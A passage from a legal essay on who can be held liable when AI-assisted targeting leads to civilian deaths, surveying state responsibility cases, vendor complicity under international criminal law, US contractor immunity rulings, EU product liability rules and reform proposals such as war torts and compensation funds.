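In July 2025 the European Court of Human Rights reached a similar result about Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17, which a missile brought down over eastern Ukraine in 2014, killing all 298 people on board. The judges thought the crew that fired the missile had most likely mistaken the airliner for a military aircraft. They did not decide who had fired, because Russia was responsible for both its own soldiers and the separatists. They still found that Russia had violated the right to life, because it had taken no measures to verify the target accurately. The ruling was on human rights,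 so it does not settle what distinction requires.

A Dutch court has gone further and found a breach of distinction itself. In June 2007, during a battle in the Chora valley in Afghanistan, Dutch forces ordered the bombing of a walled farm compound, which killed about twenty people. The government argued that the Taliban had been using the compound. In November 2022 the District Court of The Hague found the bombing unlawful and awarded compensation to relatives who had sued. Nobody had reported fire from the compound for about fifteen hours, and the state had not adequately explained why its forces still considered it a military target.

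The judges did not need to find that any Dutch soldier wanted to kill civilians. The case turned on what a commander could reasonably have concluded from the information that the state put forward, so missing reasons counted against the state. Under that approach, an army would have to explain why it treated the block of flats as a command post. "The program gave it 91 per cent" would be a poor answer unless the army could also show what the score was based on and how old the data were. (The judgment is a first-instance ruling by one country's court, and other courts need not follow it.)

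The second Dutch case is harder. In June 2015 Dutch F-16s bombed an Islamic State bomb factory in Hawija, Iraq. The explosives stored there blew up with far more force than planners had expected, devastating the neighbourhood and killing at least 70 civilians. The survivors' claim in The Hague depends on what the Netherlands should have known about the explosives and the people living nearby, which is a matter of proportionality and precautions rather than distinction, because the factory was a military target.

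Much of that information came from the United States, which led the coalition. A Dutch commission of inquiry concluded in January 2025 that the ministry had depended heavily on its ally's intelligence and had too little knowledge of its own about the area. Armies that share targeting software will often face this problem. The pilot's state is responsible for the bomb, but another government may hold the data that would show whether the attack was careless. The Netherlands could at least refuse the mission, and a state that makes that decision without adequate information is open to the same criticism as the duty officer.

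### Why victims seldom get this far

The Mekele award existed only because both governments had agreed to binding arbitration after their war. Victims usually have nowhere to bring a claim.

Families could sue in their own country, but foreign states have immunity there. In 2012 the ICJ held that Italy had broken international law by letting its courts hear claims against Germany over Nazi massacres and forced labour. It found that immunity applied despite the gravity of the crimes and the victims' lack of any other remedy. Some courts have refused to follow this reasoning, including Ukraine's Supreme Court in a 2022 case against Russia. A family that wins must still find assets it can seize, and state property has separate immunity from seizure. Parents from Minab could win a judgment against the United States in Tehran without ever collecting any money.

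Claimants usually fare no better in the courts of the attacking state, where few of them have lawyers. American law excludes claims arising from the combat activities of US forces in wartime. In 2016 Germany's highest civil court rejected claims over the two fuel tankers bombed near Kunduz, holding that German law on state liability did not extend to armed operations abroad. The Chora judgment is an exception.

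Governments can take up the claim, but the ICJ can hear a case only if both states have consented. Iran sued the United States there in 1989 over Flight 655, the airliner the USS Vincennes had shot down, and relied on an aviation treaty. For Minab it would need another basis, and the friendship treaty it used in several other cases against the United States ended in 2019. Under the 2001 articles, states that suffered no injury may also invoke responsibility for breaches of duties owed to the whole international community, which include the basic rules of humanitarian law. Zigane notes that these states remain reluctant even to restrict the supply of AI-enabled weapons, because of alliances and commercial interests.

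Secrecy then keeps evidence from survivors. The Dutch government confirmed its role in the Hawija bombing only in 2019, four years later and after journalists had uncovered it. Until a government admits that its aircraft carried out a strike, survivors may not know which state to sue. Judges can draw inferences from a state's silence, as they did over Mekele, but only after someone has brought that state to court.

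Victims instead receive, if anything, an ex gratia payment, which a government presents as a gesture rather than a debt. The families of those killed at the Kunduz hospital received such payments, and the Netherlands paid for reconstruction projects in Hawija on the same basis. After the Kabul drone strike, Verdict's *A Tragic Mistake* (2021) observed that the law did not require compensation, although a state that commits a wrongful act is generally expected to make reparation. These two statements are consistent only if the strike was lawful, a question that an ex gratia payment leaves open.

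### War torts

The American law professor Rebecca Crootof wants to remove the question of fault. *War Torts: Accountability for Autonomous Weapons* (2016) argues that, because autonomous weapons leave a gap in criminal law, states should be liable for the weapons' serious violations of humanitarian law, as people are for torts, the civil wrongs for which courts award damages. A second article, *War Torts* (2022), extends the idea to all weapons and proposes that states pay for serious harm to civilians in armed conflict, whether or not the attack was lawful. War crimes law would remain alongside this scheme, as criminal law exists alongside tort law within a country.

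International law already has one example of strict liability, or liability without proof of fault. Under a 1972 convention, a state that launches a space object must pay for the damage it does on the ground. When a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor scattered debris over northern Canada in 1978, Canada did not have to prove that anyone had been careless, and the Soviet Union eventually paid three million Canadian dollars. A state at war, however, causes harm every day, far more often than falling satellites do. Boutin considers strict liability for military AI worth debating but points out that it would need new rules. The states that use these weapons most would have to accept those rules.

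Of the purposes of accountability, war torts would do most for reparation. Families from the block of flats could claim compensation without knowing what the officer saw or why the program failed. They would still have to prove that the army's bomb killed their relatives and that the dead were civilians. Armies often reject reports of civilian deaths on these two points, so a useful scheme would need an independent body to settle them.

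Strict liability would do nothing for punishment, which Crootof leaves to criminal law. Its effect on finding the truth is uncertain and could be harmful. A negligence lawsuit forces the army to explain the error, while under strict liability the army could pay without disclosing what happened. Requiring the state to publish its findings when it pays would reduce this risk.

Deterrence depends on the price. At the Kunduz rate of $6,000, the 157 people whom Airwars identified at Minab would cost the United States $942,000, less than one Tomahawk cruise missile. The settlement over Flight 655 in 1996 gives a higher figure. Without admitting liability, the United States agreed to pay $300,000 for each Iranian victim who earned a wage and $150,000 for each one who did not. If all 34 adults at Minab earned wages, the same rates would give

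34 × $300,000 + 123 × $150,000 = $28.65 million

That is about the price of fourteen Tomahawks. Neither sum would slow a rich country at war. Even a smaller sum might influence an armed service if it came from the targeting command's own budget, because the people who set the daily number of targets would see the cost.

Critics object that such a scheme puts a price on unlawful killing, so that a wealthy state could treat dead civilians as an operating expense. Some evidence supports the general worry. The economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini reported in 2000 that when day-care centres in Haifa began to fine parents who collected their children late, more parents came late. The fine seems to have turned an obligation into a service that parents could buy. The fine was small, and armies may not respond as parents do, but a low fixed tariff for civilian deaths could have a similar effect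 on planners.

Governments already pay fixed sums for civilian deaths, though, and they choose the amount, the recipients and the wording. War torts would at least make the payment a legal debt that a family could enforce. Crootof's design also answers part of the objection, because paying would not make an unlawful attack lawful. The state would still have to stop the conduct and could still face a finding of breach. The objection becomes serious if payment replaces that finding. The 2022 version makes this more likely, since a state that owes the same sum for a lawful strike and an unlawful one can pay without conceding which it was. A claims body could avoid this by paying the family first and then ruling separately whether the state had broken the law.

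## Can the makers of targeting software be held liable today?

Under present law, criminal charges and lawsuits against the makers of targeting software would probably fail. A state can compensate the victims of a mistaken strike without anyone examining the role of the company that sold it the software. After the strike on the block of flats, prosecutors could look for an executive or engineer to charge, but they would be unable to prove a guilty mind and would usually have no applicable crime. The survivors could sue the company, but they would face defences that American courts developed for the makers of helicopters and naval combat systems.

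### Purpose or knowledge

Article 25(1) of the Rome Statute gives the ICC jurisdiction over natural persons, meaning human beings. During the 1998 treaty negotiations, France proposed letting the court try companies too. The proposal failed after objections that it was incompatible with the idea of such a court, according to *Of code and consequence*, an article on AI and incitement to genocide. Executives and engineers can still stand trial as individuals. *Contemporary accomplices*, published on the ICRC's Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog in October 2026, considers whether providers of AI targeting systems could be liable in this way.

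The charge that best fits a software maker is assisting a crime. Article 25(3)(c) of the Rome Statute covers anyone who, "for the purpose of facilitating" a crime, helps to commit it, "including providing the means". A program that finds targets could be a means, but the maker's purpose would be harder to prove. In a 2016 judgment about bribed witnesses, ICC judges held that a helper must aim to facilitate the offence, and that knowing his conduct will help is not enough.

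Customary international law requires less. The Yugoslavia tribunal held in 1998 that help must have a substantial effect on the crime and that the helper must know he is assisting it, but he need not share the perpetrator's aim. In 2013 its appeal judges acquitted Momčilo Perišić, a Yugoslav general who had sent arms and officers to the Bosnian Serb army, because his help was not "specifically directed" at that army's crimes. A different appeal bench rejected that extra condition a year later. The Special Court for Sierra Leone also applied the knowledge standard when it upheld the conviction of Charles Taylor, Liberia's former president, for helping rebels in the neighboring country.

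Suppose a company's engineer, working in a customer's operations room, sees officers add the homes of enemy officials' families to the target list out of revenge. He tells his chief executive, who renews the contract because it is the firm's largest. Under customary law, the executive is guilty if the program substantially helps the strikes that follow. Under Article 25(3)(c), he can answer that he only wanted the fee. A prosecutor might reply that he wanted the software to work, and that on those days working meant helping to hit the houses. That argument has some force but is hard to reconcile with the 2016 judgment.

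Article 25(3)(d) gives the prosecutor a better chance. It covers contributions to a crime by a group acting with a common purpose, and the contributor need only know that the group intends to commit the crime. ICC judges used it to convict Germain Katanga over the attack on Bogoro. In a 2011 case, however, judges held that a contribution must at least be significant, since otherwise every landlord, grocer or taxpayer who did something useful for a criminal group could be liable. The crime must also be part of the common purpose. Katanga's judges acquitted him of the rapes at Bogoro because they could not find that the attackers' common purpose included rape. An army at war is not a criminal group, so prosecutors would have to identify the officers who agreed on the revenge strikes and show that the executive knew of their plan, which they probably could in this example.

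The vendor could not be held liable as an accomplice in the case of the block of flats. The duty officer made an honest mistake, so there was no war crime for the vendor to assist. Scharf and Bazzy propose calling the program a "digital co-perpetrator", but that would not turn the mistake into a war crime.

Most real suppliers would fall between these two examples. They read in the press that a customer's strikes have killed many civilians, but they do not know that anyone intends to strike civilians next week. Such general knowledge is weak evidence that a supplier knew of a crime, but it becomes stronger over time if the supplier provides software over the internet. An arms maker cannot recall a shell it delivered last year, whereas a cloud provider can stop its service, and if it continues, it acts with whatever knowledge it has acquired by then. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some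 services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry, after the *Guardian* had reported that Israeli intelligence stored recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers.

### Code written before the war

A programmer could also be the perpetrator. Bo and colleagues accept that someone who develops an autonomous weapon intending it to attack protected people could be criminally responsible, but they find it unclear when a developer's ordinary work would amount to participation in a war crime. Sabotage is the clear case. If a programmer alters a drone's classifier so that it labels ambulances as army trucks, the crew that launches the drone is innocent, and the programmer has used the crew just as an analyst would by planting a false entry on a target list.

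Timing complicates even this case. The Elements of Crimes require that the conduct took place in the context of an armed conflict and was associated with it, and that the perpetrator was aware of the facts that established the conflict. A programmer who finished his work in peacetime in 2019 seems to meet neither condition if a war begins in 2026.

One answer is that the relevant conduct is the attack, which takes place during the war. A man who buries a mine under a village road, intending it to kill villagers when the invasion comes, should not escape liability just because the war had not begun. But the treaty also requires awareness of the war, which he could not have had before it started. This is less of a problem if prosecutors charge the programmer as an accessory, because international tribunals have long accepted that help can come before the crime. Only the crime then needs a link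 to the war.

Vendors update targeting software while armies are using it, and may retrain it on data from the current campaign, so the assumption that code is finished in peacetime is also becoming outdated. An engineer who changes a threshold in the third week of a war knows that the war is under way.

A developer's state of mind would still probably protect him from conviction. Scharf and Bazzy note that developers often change interfaces and the way data is presented to bring operators' behaviour into line with the system's goals. A designer who removes the date of each database entry because it slows approvals makes a mistaken strike more likely, and an inquiry should hear from him. But he was at worst reckless, and on the narrow reading of the Rome Statute recklessness is not enough to convict him.

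### Gas, chemicals, cement and oil

No court seems to have convicted anyone for supplying targeting software, but courts have tried suppliers of other products. In March 1946 a British military court in Hamburg tried three men from Tesch & Stabenow, a firm that had sold the pesticide Zyklon B to Auschwitz. The judge advocate, who advised the court on the law, said the court had to be sure of three facts: that the gas had killed Allied nationals, that the firm had supplied it, and that the accused knew it was for killing people. The prosecution did not have to prove that the men wanted anyone to die. The defence said the men thought the SS used the gas to kill lice.

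In the Zyklon B case of 1946, a British military court convicted Bruno Tesch, whose firm supplied the poison gas to Auschwitz, and his deputy, Karl Weinbacher. Both men were hanged. The court acquitted the firm's gassing technician, Joachim Drosihn, and there was no evidence that he could have influenced or prevented the deliveries. The evidence that Weinbacher knew the gas was being used to kill people was largely circumstantial, and much of it was that he had run the business during Tesch's long absences. The court gave no written reasons, which limits what later lawyers can draw from the case. Still, the distinction between the men who controlled the sales and the technician who did not would apply readily to a software company, where an executive who renewed the contract would be more exposed to liability than an engineer who maintained the product.

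Zyklon B, like targeting software, had lawful uses, but using it on prisoners was always illegal. Targeting software is meant to lead to attacks, and most of those may be legal. Frans van Anraat, a Dutch trader, also sold a product with civilian uses. In the 1980s he supplied Iraq with large amounts of thiodiglycol, an industrial chemical from which Saddam Hussein's government made mustard gas. A Dutch appeal court found in 2007 that he had known what the Iraqis were doing with it and sentenced him to 17 years for complicity in war crimes. It acquitted him of complicity in genocide because it could not establish that he knew of any intent to destroy the Kurds. The Supreme Court later cut his sentence by six months.

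On 13 April 2026 a Paris court convicted the cement maker Lafarge of financing terrorism and breaking financial sanctions. The company had paid armed groups, including Islamic State, to keep a plant running in northern Syria during the civil war. JusticeInfo's *Tough verdict against cement group Lafarge* (2026) puts the payments at nearly €5.6 million in 2013 and 2014. The court sentenced the former chief executive, Bruno Lafont, to six years in prison and his former deputy to five, and had both jailed at once. It fined Lafarge €1.125 million, the maximum for the terrorism offence, and fined the company and four former executives jointly a further €4.57 million for breaking sanctions. Lafarge and eight other defendants, including Lafont, have appealed, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *France* (2026).

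Lafarge's lawyers argued that the Syrian subsidiary was a separate legal entity. The judges replied that the parent had controlled it in practice. Kiefer and Lavite (2026), who work for two organizations behind the case, report in *An unprecedented verdict* that the judges considered the defendants' awareness of what the groups did enough to prove intent, even though the defendants acted for profit and did not share the groups' ideology.

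That finding concerns an offence which punishes the payment itself, so prosecutors did not have to link the money to a particular killing. The separate investigation of Lafarge for complicity in crimes against humanity, which is still open, is closer to the sale of software to a national army. TRIAL International's *Lafarge SA, Bruno Lafont and others* recounts that the Paris appeal court dropped the charge in 2019 because the payments had an economic purpose and the company did not intend to take part in such crimes. France's highest court set that decision aside in 2021, holding that an accomplice need only know that others are committing or about to commit crimes against humanity and help them do so. The same court confirmed the charge in January 2024, as Peters & Peters' *Lafarge charged with complicity in crimes against humanity* describes. If French judges take the same view of war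 crimes, the chief executive who only wanted his fee would have a poor defence in Paris, though a respectable one at the ICC.

The other case, in Stockholm, is against Ian Lundin and Alex Schneiter, former heads of the Swedish company Lundin Oil, who are accused of complicity in war crimes in what is now South Sudan. Prosecutors say the company asked the Sudanese government to secure a potential oilfield, knowing that this meant taking the area by force, ThePrint reports. The army and allied militias then attacked civilians. Both men deny the charges. The trial, the longest in Swedish history, opened in September 2023 after an investigation that produced an 80,000-page report, according to JusticeInfo's *Swedish court to rule in December on oil execs*. Prosecutors asked for ten years in prison for Lundin and six for Schneiter, according to Arab News' *Swedish court to rule in December on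 oil execs* (2026).

The Stockholm district court has postponed its judgment from 3 December 2026 to 17 February 2027 because the judges need more time to draft it, according to its notice *Judgment in the case concerning complicity in grave war crimes in Sudan* (Stockholms tingsrätt, 2026). *Advokaterna om uppskjuten dom* (Johansson, 2026) quotes a defence lawyer who regards anything but a full acquittal as unthinkable. A conviction would only partly help prosecutors of software suppliers, because Lundin's executives allegedly asked an army to do something, whereas vendors seldom ask their customers to attack anyone. But Swedish law counts indifference to a known risk as a form of intent, so the judgment could show how much businessmen must know about a customer's methods before continuing to deal with that customer becomes a crime.

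### The escape hatch and the contractor defence

For an ordinary mistake such as the one at the block of flats, the families' remaining hope is to sue for damages. American law matters most because many of the companies that sell targeting software are American.

In 1983 a Marine Corps helicopter crashed into the sea off Virginia. David Boyle, the co-pilot, survived the impact but drowned, and his father blamed an escape hatch that opened outwards, against the pressure of the water. A jury awarded him $725,000 from the manufacturer. In 1988, in *Boyle v. United Technologies*, the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that a military supplier is not liable under state law for a design defect if:

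1. the government approved reasonably precise specifications;
2. the equipment conformed to them;
3. the supplier warned the government about dangers that it knew of and the government did not.

The majority reasoned that choosing a design for military equipment involves trade-offs between safety and combat performance, which the law leaves to the government. If suppliers were liable for those choices, they would charge the government higher prices to cover the cost.

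These conditions are easier to apply to a helicopter hatch than to software that learns. An army may specify that the software must recognize command posts nine times out of ten without any official deciding how it should treat an eight-month-old record. The Court gave the example of an officer who orders stock helicopters by model number. The defence would not apply there, because the government has no real interest in how the hatches open. A commercial AI model that an army buys by subscription seems similar. Bruun and Goussac (2026), in *Collaboration without over-reliance*, worry that states will rely too heavily on industry to make military AI "lawful by design", and describe what the law requires of AI suppliers in practice as an open question. Such reliance also weakens the supplier's defence, because the supplier can no longer say that the government chose the feature that failed.

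The third condition works badly for software. The Court added it so that suppliers would not hide what they knew, but it covers only dangers they knew about. The developers in the imaginary case had never tested the program on old records, so they had nothing to warn of. A competitor that ran the test, found the fault and kept quiet would lose the defence, so the law would treat it more harshly than a company that never tested. However, a court might hold that a firm that deliberately avoided the test knew enough to fail the condition.

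### Flight 655 and the makers of Aegis

*Boyle* assumes that someone owed the victim a duty of care. In 1992, a court in California held that no one owes that duty to people attacked by the United States.

When the USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, killing all 290 people on board, its crew was using Aegis, a combat system that links radar, computers and missiles. Aegis worked much like a decision-support system that day, displaying information about approaching aircraft while the captain decided whether to fire. The system's records showed the airliner climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards the ship. The navy's inquiry blamed stress and the crew's expectations. It also recommended considering whether the large screens should show if an aircraft was climbing or descending, so the display's design may have played a part.

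Relatives of some of the dead sued the United States and several companies that had helped build Aegis. In *Koohi v. United States*, the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit dismissed every claim. The Federal Tort Claims Act, which lets people sue the American government for negligence, excludes claims arising from the military's "combatant activities" in "time of war". The judges held that this exception applies even without a declaration of war, and they extended it to the companies. They reasoned that the military owes no duty of reasonable care in combat to the people against whom it directs force, and that a lawsuit against the makers of its weapons would bring back a duty that Congress had left out. They added that the result would have been the same if the crew had shot down the airliner deliberately.

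The judges reasoned in part that fear of lawsuits should not make troops cautious when boldness may be necessary. That makes sense for a captain with a few minutes to decide, but much less for an engineer who chose a screen layout years earlier, under no threat, and whose caution is desirable. The judges also thought it odd to compensate a few victims of negligence when war harms so many people, an argument that applies to companies as much as to crews.

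*Koohi* is the closest historical case to AI-assisted targeting, and it is worse for victims than *Boyle* because the protection it gives does not depend on specifications or warnings. If American forces had bombed the block of flats, the families would lose under *Koohi* even if they proved that the program was defective and the vendor knew. Other courts built on the decision. In 2009 a federal appeals court in Washington used the same exception to dismiss claims by Iraqi detainees against companies that had supplied interpreters and interrogators at Abu Ghraib prison, because the contractors had worked within a military chain of command. A contractor that departed from its instructions may have less protection. The Supreme Court heard a case on that issue, *Hencely v. Fluor*, in November 2025. The plaintiff was a soldier wounded by a suicide bomber at an American base in Afghanistan.

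American companies also sell to other armies, and judges have declined to rule on those sales for different reasons. In 2007 the Ninth Circuit dismissed a suit against Caterpillar over bulldozers that the Israeli army had used to demolish homes. The plaintiffs were Palestinian families and the parents of Rachel Corrie, an American activist. The United States had paid for the bulldozers, so the judges thought a ruling against Caterpillar would amount to a ruling on American foreign policy.

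### Cisco and CACI

For many years the Alien Tort Statute of 1789 seemed to offer a way around these obstacles. It lets foreigners sue in American federal courts over wrongs that violate international law. *Boyle* and *Koohi* displace claims under state law, but claims under the statute did not rest on state law.

The most relevant attempt to hold a maker liable was a lawsuit against Cisco, which makes networking equipment. It is relevant because software that helps a state find people is similar to software that helps an army find targets. Followers of Falun Gong, a religious movement that the Chinese government persecutes, alleged that Cisco had aided torture, forced labour and killings by developing surveillance technology that allowed the authorities to identify and catch them. In 2023 the Ninth Circuit allowed the claim to go ahead, finding that liability for aiding and abetting was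 sufficiently well established in international law.

The U.S. Supreme Court ended that possibility on 23 June 2026 in *Cisco Systems, Inc., et al. v. Doe et al* (2026). Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote that courts may not create any new right to sue for violations of international norms, so there can be no liability under the Alien Tort Statute for aiding them either. The opinion reasons that such suits interfere with foreign policy and that the power to create rights to sue belongs to Congress. Jenner & Block's *Supreme Court Further Limits Liability Under the ATS and TVPA* explains that only three causes of action remain, concerning piracy, ambassadors and safe conducts, all of which lawyers already recognized in the eighteenth century.

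The vote on this point was six to three, according to FBT Gibbons' *Supreme Court Closes the Door on Alien Tort Claims*. The Court also held, eight to one, that the Torture Victim Protection Act of 1991 does not reach people who only assist torture. That act would seldom have helped the victims of a mistaken strike, because it covers only torture and extrajudicial killing on behalf of a foreign state and allows suits only against individuals.

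The Court held that victims may not sue in American courts over help given to an army in committing war crimes unless Congress lets them. It did not hold that such help is lawful. The worry about foreign policy would apply fully to targeting software. A lower-court judge had pointed out that finding Cisco liable would first require finding that Chinese authorities had broken international law. Similarly, a suit against the vendor of a targeting program would require a judge to rule on whether a foreign army's strikes were lawful, and that army might be an ally's.

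The decision soon undid the one major success against a military contractor. In 2008, three Iraqis whom American forces had held at Abu Ghraib sued CACI, which supplied interrogators there. Theirs is the only case by victims of torture after 11 September 2001 to have reached trial, according to the Center for Constitutional Rights, whose lawyers represent them. In November 2024 a jury found CACI liable for conspiring in torture and in cruel, inhuman and degrading treatment, and awarded $42 million. The Fourth Circuit upheld the verdict in March 2026, reasoning that the United States had controlled the prison and that some of the unlawful conduct took place in America, as Transnational Litigation Blog's *Fourth Circuit Affirms $42 Million Jury Verdict in Abu Ghraib Case* explains. The court also held that CACI did not automatically share the government's immunity. Chambers' *Enemy of all mankind*,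 written for contractors, read the ruling as requiring them to prove that the government had specifically authorized what they did.

On 28 August the Fourth Circuit withdrew its support for the verdict, holding in *Al Shimari v. CACI Premier Tech., Inc* (2026) that the Supreme Court's decision in *Cisco* foreclosed the claims, as Transnational Litigation Blog's *Fallout from Cisco in Human Rights Cases, Part I* (2026) reports. The plaintiffs asked the Supreme Court on 30 November to restore the award, according to Center for Constitutional Rights' *Iraqis Tortured at Abu Ghraib Ask Supreme Court to Restore Historic Verdict* (2026). They may have better arguments than Cisco's opponents, because a jury found that CACI took part in a conspiracy and did not merely sell something. But the Supreme Court's reasoning concerned whether plaintiffs can sue at all, which is a problem for both groups.

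### What European law leaves open

The European Union's AI Act, its main law on artificial intelligence, does not apply to systems that companies sell or armies use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. According to its preamble, public international law is the more suitable framework for AI in the use of lethal force. The Act does cover a system that a company sells for both military and civilian purposes. It also covers a general-purpose language model on the European market, even if an army also builds it into targeting software. But the resulting duties concern the civilian side. The Act imposes obligations and fines but gives victims no claim for compensation.

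The EU's new Product Liability Directive comes closer to covering targeting software. It applies to products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026, and it makes manufacturers pay for death, injury and property damage caused by a defective product, without proof of negligence. It expressly treats software as a product and, unlike the AI Act, does not exclude military goods. It also has no equivalent of the *Boyle* defence, although a manufacturer escapes liability if the defect resulted from complying with legal requirements, and some vendors may argue that a defence ministry's specifications count as such. A vendor could not reduce its liability to the victim by blaming a careless approver, because the directive does not allow reductions for the acts of third parties.

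Few families may be able to use the EU's new product liability directive. Under EU rules, the country whose law governs a product claim depends largely on where the product was on sale and who bought it there. If the Dutch air force buys a program in the Netherlands and a strike abroad kills a family, Dutch law, including the directive, would probably apply. If a French company sells the same program to an army outside the EU, the law of the buyer's country would normally apply, and the directive would not. Software already in service before 9 December stays under the old directive of 1985, which did not mention software.

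The claimants would then have to prove a defect. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect, or that the law requires. No one is entitled to expect a weapon to be safe for its target, but a civilian is perhaps entitled to expect that a program for finding command posts will not mistake homes for them more often than its maker claimed. No court has ruled on what the standard means for such a product. The directive eases the burden of proof in several ways. For example, judges must presume a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of harm. The AI Act sets many such rules for civilian AI but excludes software that is exclusively military, which makes claims against the makers of that software harder to prove under the directive.

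Courts can also order a manufacturer to disclose evidence once a claim is plausible. The manufacturer may hold the test results, but the strike log and the target file belong to the army, which will probably claim secrecy.

The strike on the block of flats shows how a trial might go. The vendor would say that the fatal error lay in the army's own database, and the directive's preamble does say that information is not a product. The families would answer that they are complaining about the program rather than the database entry, because the program turned an eight-month-old record into a confidence score of 91 per cent and did not show the officer how old the record was.

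## Would new forms of liability for companies work?

Under present law, the vendor whose program turned an eight-month-old record into a score of 91 per cent would probably pay nothing. Reformers have proposed letting an international court convict companies, or even machines. They have also proposed that legislators narrow contractors' immunity, make developers pay without proof of fault, or make vendors finance insurance or a compensation fund. The proposals differ in who would pay the families from the block of flats and in what someone would have to prove first.

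### Convicting a company

In June 2014 the African Union adopted the Malabo Protocol, which would give a planned African court the power to try international crimes. Article 46C would extend that power to companies. An international court has convicted a company before, though not of a war crime. In 2016 the Special Tribunal for Lebanon convicted a newspaper publisher of contempt and fined it €6,000.

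Article 46C also sets out how to prove a company's intention and knowledge. Prosecutors can prove intention by showing that the criminal act was company policy, and judges may infer a policy if that is the most reasonable explanation of what the company did. For knowledge, it is enough that people in the company had the relevant information, or should have had it, even if no single employee had all of it. If an engineer knows that the program ignores the age of records, and a sales manager knows that the customer's records are years old, the company is treated as knowing both facts. After the strike in Minab, by contrast, prosecutors could not attribute the analyst's knowledge to the planners, who lacked it.

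The vendor in the imaginary case would still not be liable, because it had no policy of attacking homes and the duty officer's honest mistake was not a war crime. A company that renewed its contract after learning of revenge strikes would be at real risk of conviction. The court could fine it and order it to compensate the victims, and the trial would make its internal messages public. Article 46C would therefore serve all four purposes of accountability fairly well after a deliberate crime, but hardly any after a mistake.

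The protocol needs fifteen ratifications to enter into force and is still far short of them. Even if it takes effect, the court would mostly deal with crimes connected to its member states, and weapons manufacturers are often based elsewhere. Scharf and Bazzy mention reports that Turkish Kargu-2 drones operated autonomously in Libya in 2020. If Libya joined, the court could try a foreign manufacturer over a later attack there, but to enforce a financial penalty it would need to find the company's assets in a country willing to seize them.

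### Fining the machine

In *Constructing “Electronic Liability” for International Crimes*, Swart (2023) proposes that the International Criminal Court be able to convict autonomous machines themselves. States would first amend the Rome Statute to cover more than human beings. Swart points out that the law already treats companies as legal persons and that New Zealand has given a river the same status. Because a machine has no guilty mind, the court would apply strict liability, so prosecutors would have to prove only that the machine caused the harm. The penalty would be a fine, perhaps with guarantees that the conduct would not recur, and the people behind the machine could still stand trial.

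Unlike a company, a program owns no property and so cannot pay a fine. Swart expects the "unseen" manufacturer or programmer to bear the cost, but then the proposal amounts to strict liability for the manufacturer, with a machine as the nominal defendant. The suggested amendment would open the court to legal persons in general, so prosecutors could charge the company instead. The amendment would also need ratification by seven-eighths of the court's members, more than a hundred states.

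Paul Williams and Ryan Westlake would use the Yugoslavia tribunal's doctrine of joint criminal enterprise to hold people who take part in an AI-assisted military system liable, whatever they intended. In its widest form, the doctrine makes a member of a criminal group liable for foreseeable crimes that other members commit beyond the group's plan. Scharf and Bazzy, who think serious crimes should require fault, reply that a test of foreseeability is still a test of fault. They add that the doctrine's legal foundations are weak, that the Rome Statute omits its widest form, and that the tribunal for Khmer Rouge crimes in Cambodia rejected that form. A simpler objection is that the doctrine requires a common criminal plan, and running a targeting program is not one.

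Swart answers the demand for fault by arguing that retribution is only one purpose of international criminal law, and that strict liability can also deter, strengthen accountability and help to establish the facts. It can, but a civil court can order payment for the same reasons without convicting anybody. A conviction adds condemnation, and condemning a defendant whom nobody has shown to be at fault is unfair, or meaningless if the defendant is a program. Chatham House likewise finds that the gravity of the label "international crime" weighs against liability without fault.

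Strict liability discourages deliberate ignorance better than accessory liability does. Swart worries that developers will avoid learning how their systems behave if only knowledge makes them liable. Accessory liability, which Scharf and Bazzy propose, would not prevent this, because a developer who has learned nothing can still deny knowing. Under strict liability, developers would gain nothing from staying ignorant, because they would be liable whatever they knew.

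### Narrowing the contractors' immunity

Congress could also let victims sue American vendors for negligence. It would have to cut back the protections that American courts gave to the makers of helicopters and combat systems. It would also have to give foreign victims a right to sue, because the Supreme Court has left that decision to Congress. A moderate version would keep the immunity for any feature that officials had actually chosen, provided that the company had tested for common failures and reported the results. A company that never tested its program on old records would lose its protection, while under current law not knowing about the program's failures helps the company avoid liability.

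The families would sue in an American court and have to prove that the vendor failed to take reasonable care and that this failure contributed to the strike. Of all the proposals, this proposal would probably reveal the most about a mistaken strike, because claimants in American lawsuits can demand test results and internal emails. It would punish nobody, and compensation would come late, if at all.

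Secrecy could defeat such a suit even without immunity. Five men who said the CIA had sent them abroad for torture sued Jeppesen Dataplan, a Boeing subsidiary that had allegedly planned the flights. In 2010 a federal appeals court voted six to five to dismiss the case because continuing it would have risked exposing state secrets. Evidence about a targeting program would be at least as sensitive, so Congress would also have to provide a way for judges to examine secret files.

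### Strict liability for developers

Under strict liability, the families would have to show that the program had proposed the building, that it was not a military target and that the strike had killed their relatives. Unlike claimants under the EU's new directive on defective products, they would not need to prove a defect. An ordinary civil court would hear the case, and the vendor would pay any damages.

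Swart's main support is *Escola v. Coca-Cola*, a 1944 California case about a waitress whose hand was injured by an exploding bottle. The passage Swart attributes to the court comes from a separate opinion by Justice Roger Traynor, who argued that a manufacturer should pay even when it was not negligent. Traynor reasoned that the manufacturer can foresee some hazards and guard against them, and can insure against the rest and spread the cost among its customers.

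Unlike a soft drink maker, which has millions of customers, a company that makes targeting software may have only one, the army that carried out the strike. The company would raise its price to cover expected claims, so taxpayers would pay in the end. That result is acceptable, because the state ought to pay for its mistaken strikes anyway. Liability would therefore deter errors mainly by making error-prone software more expensive to supply than reliable software.

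### Insurance and a fund

A court judgment is worth little if the vendor is bankrupt, so legislators could require vendors to carry insurance. But commercial policies commonly exclude war, and that exclusion would apply to every claim over a mistaken strike. Insurers would probably refuse or demand very high premiums unless the state covered the largest losses. The United States already requires sellers of certain approved anti-terrorism technologies to carry insurance, and in return limits their liability to the insured amount. Targeting vendors would probably ask for the same limit.

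The alternative is a fund like the one for oil tanker spills. The tanker's owner pays for a spill up to a limit without proof of fault, and a fund financed by companies that receive oil covers losses above it. Neither pays if an act of war caused the spill. For targeting software, each vendor could pay a percentage of its contract revenue into a fund. A claims body would pay families who showed that a strike by a participating army had killed a civilian relative, whether or not they could prove what the program did.

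The percentage could be small. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s CEO says he doesn’t know if Claude was used* (2026) puts the Pentagon's contract with Palantir for the Maven targeting system at $1.3 billion. One per cent of that is $13 million, enough to pay $300,000 for each of 43 deaths. At the rates of the Flight 655 settlement, compensation for Minab would have been $28.65 million, or about 2.2 per cent of the contract.

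### The same strike under three rules

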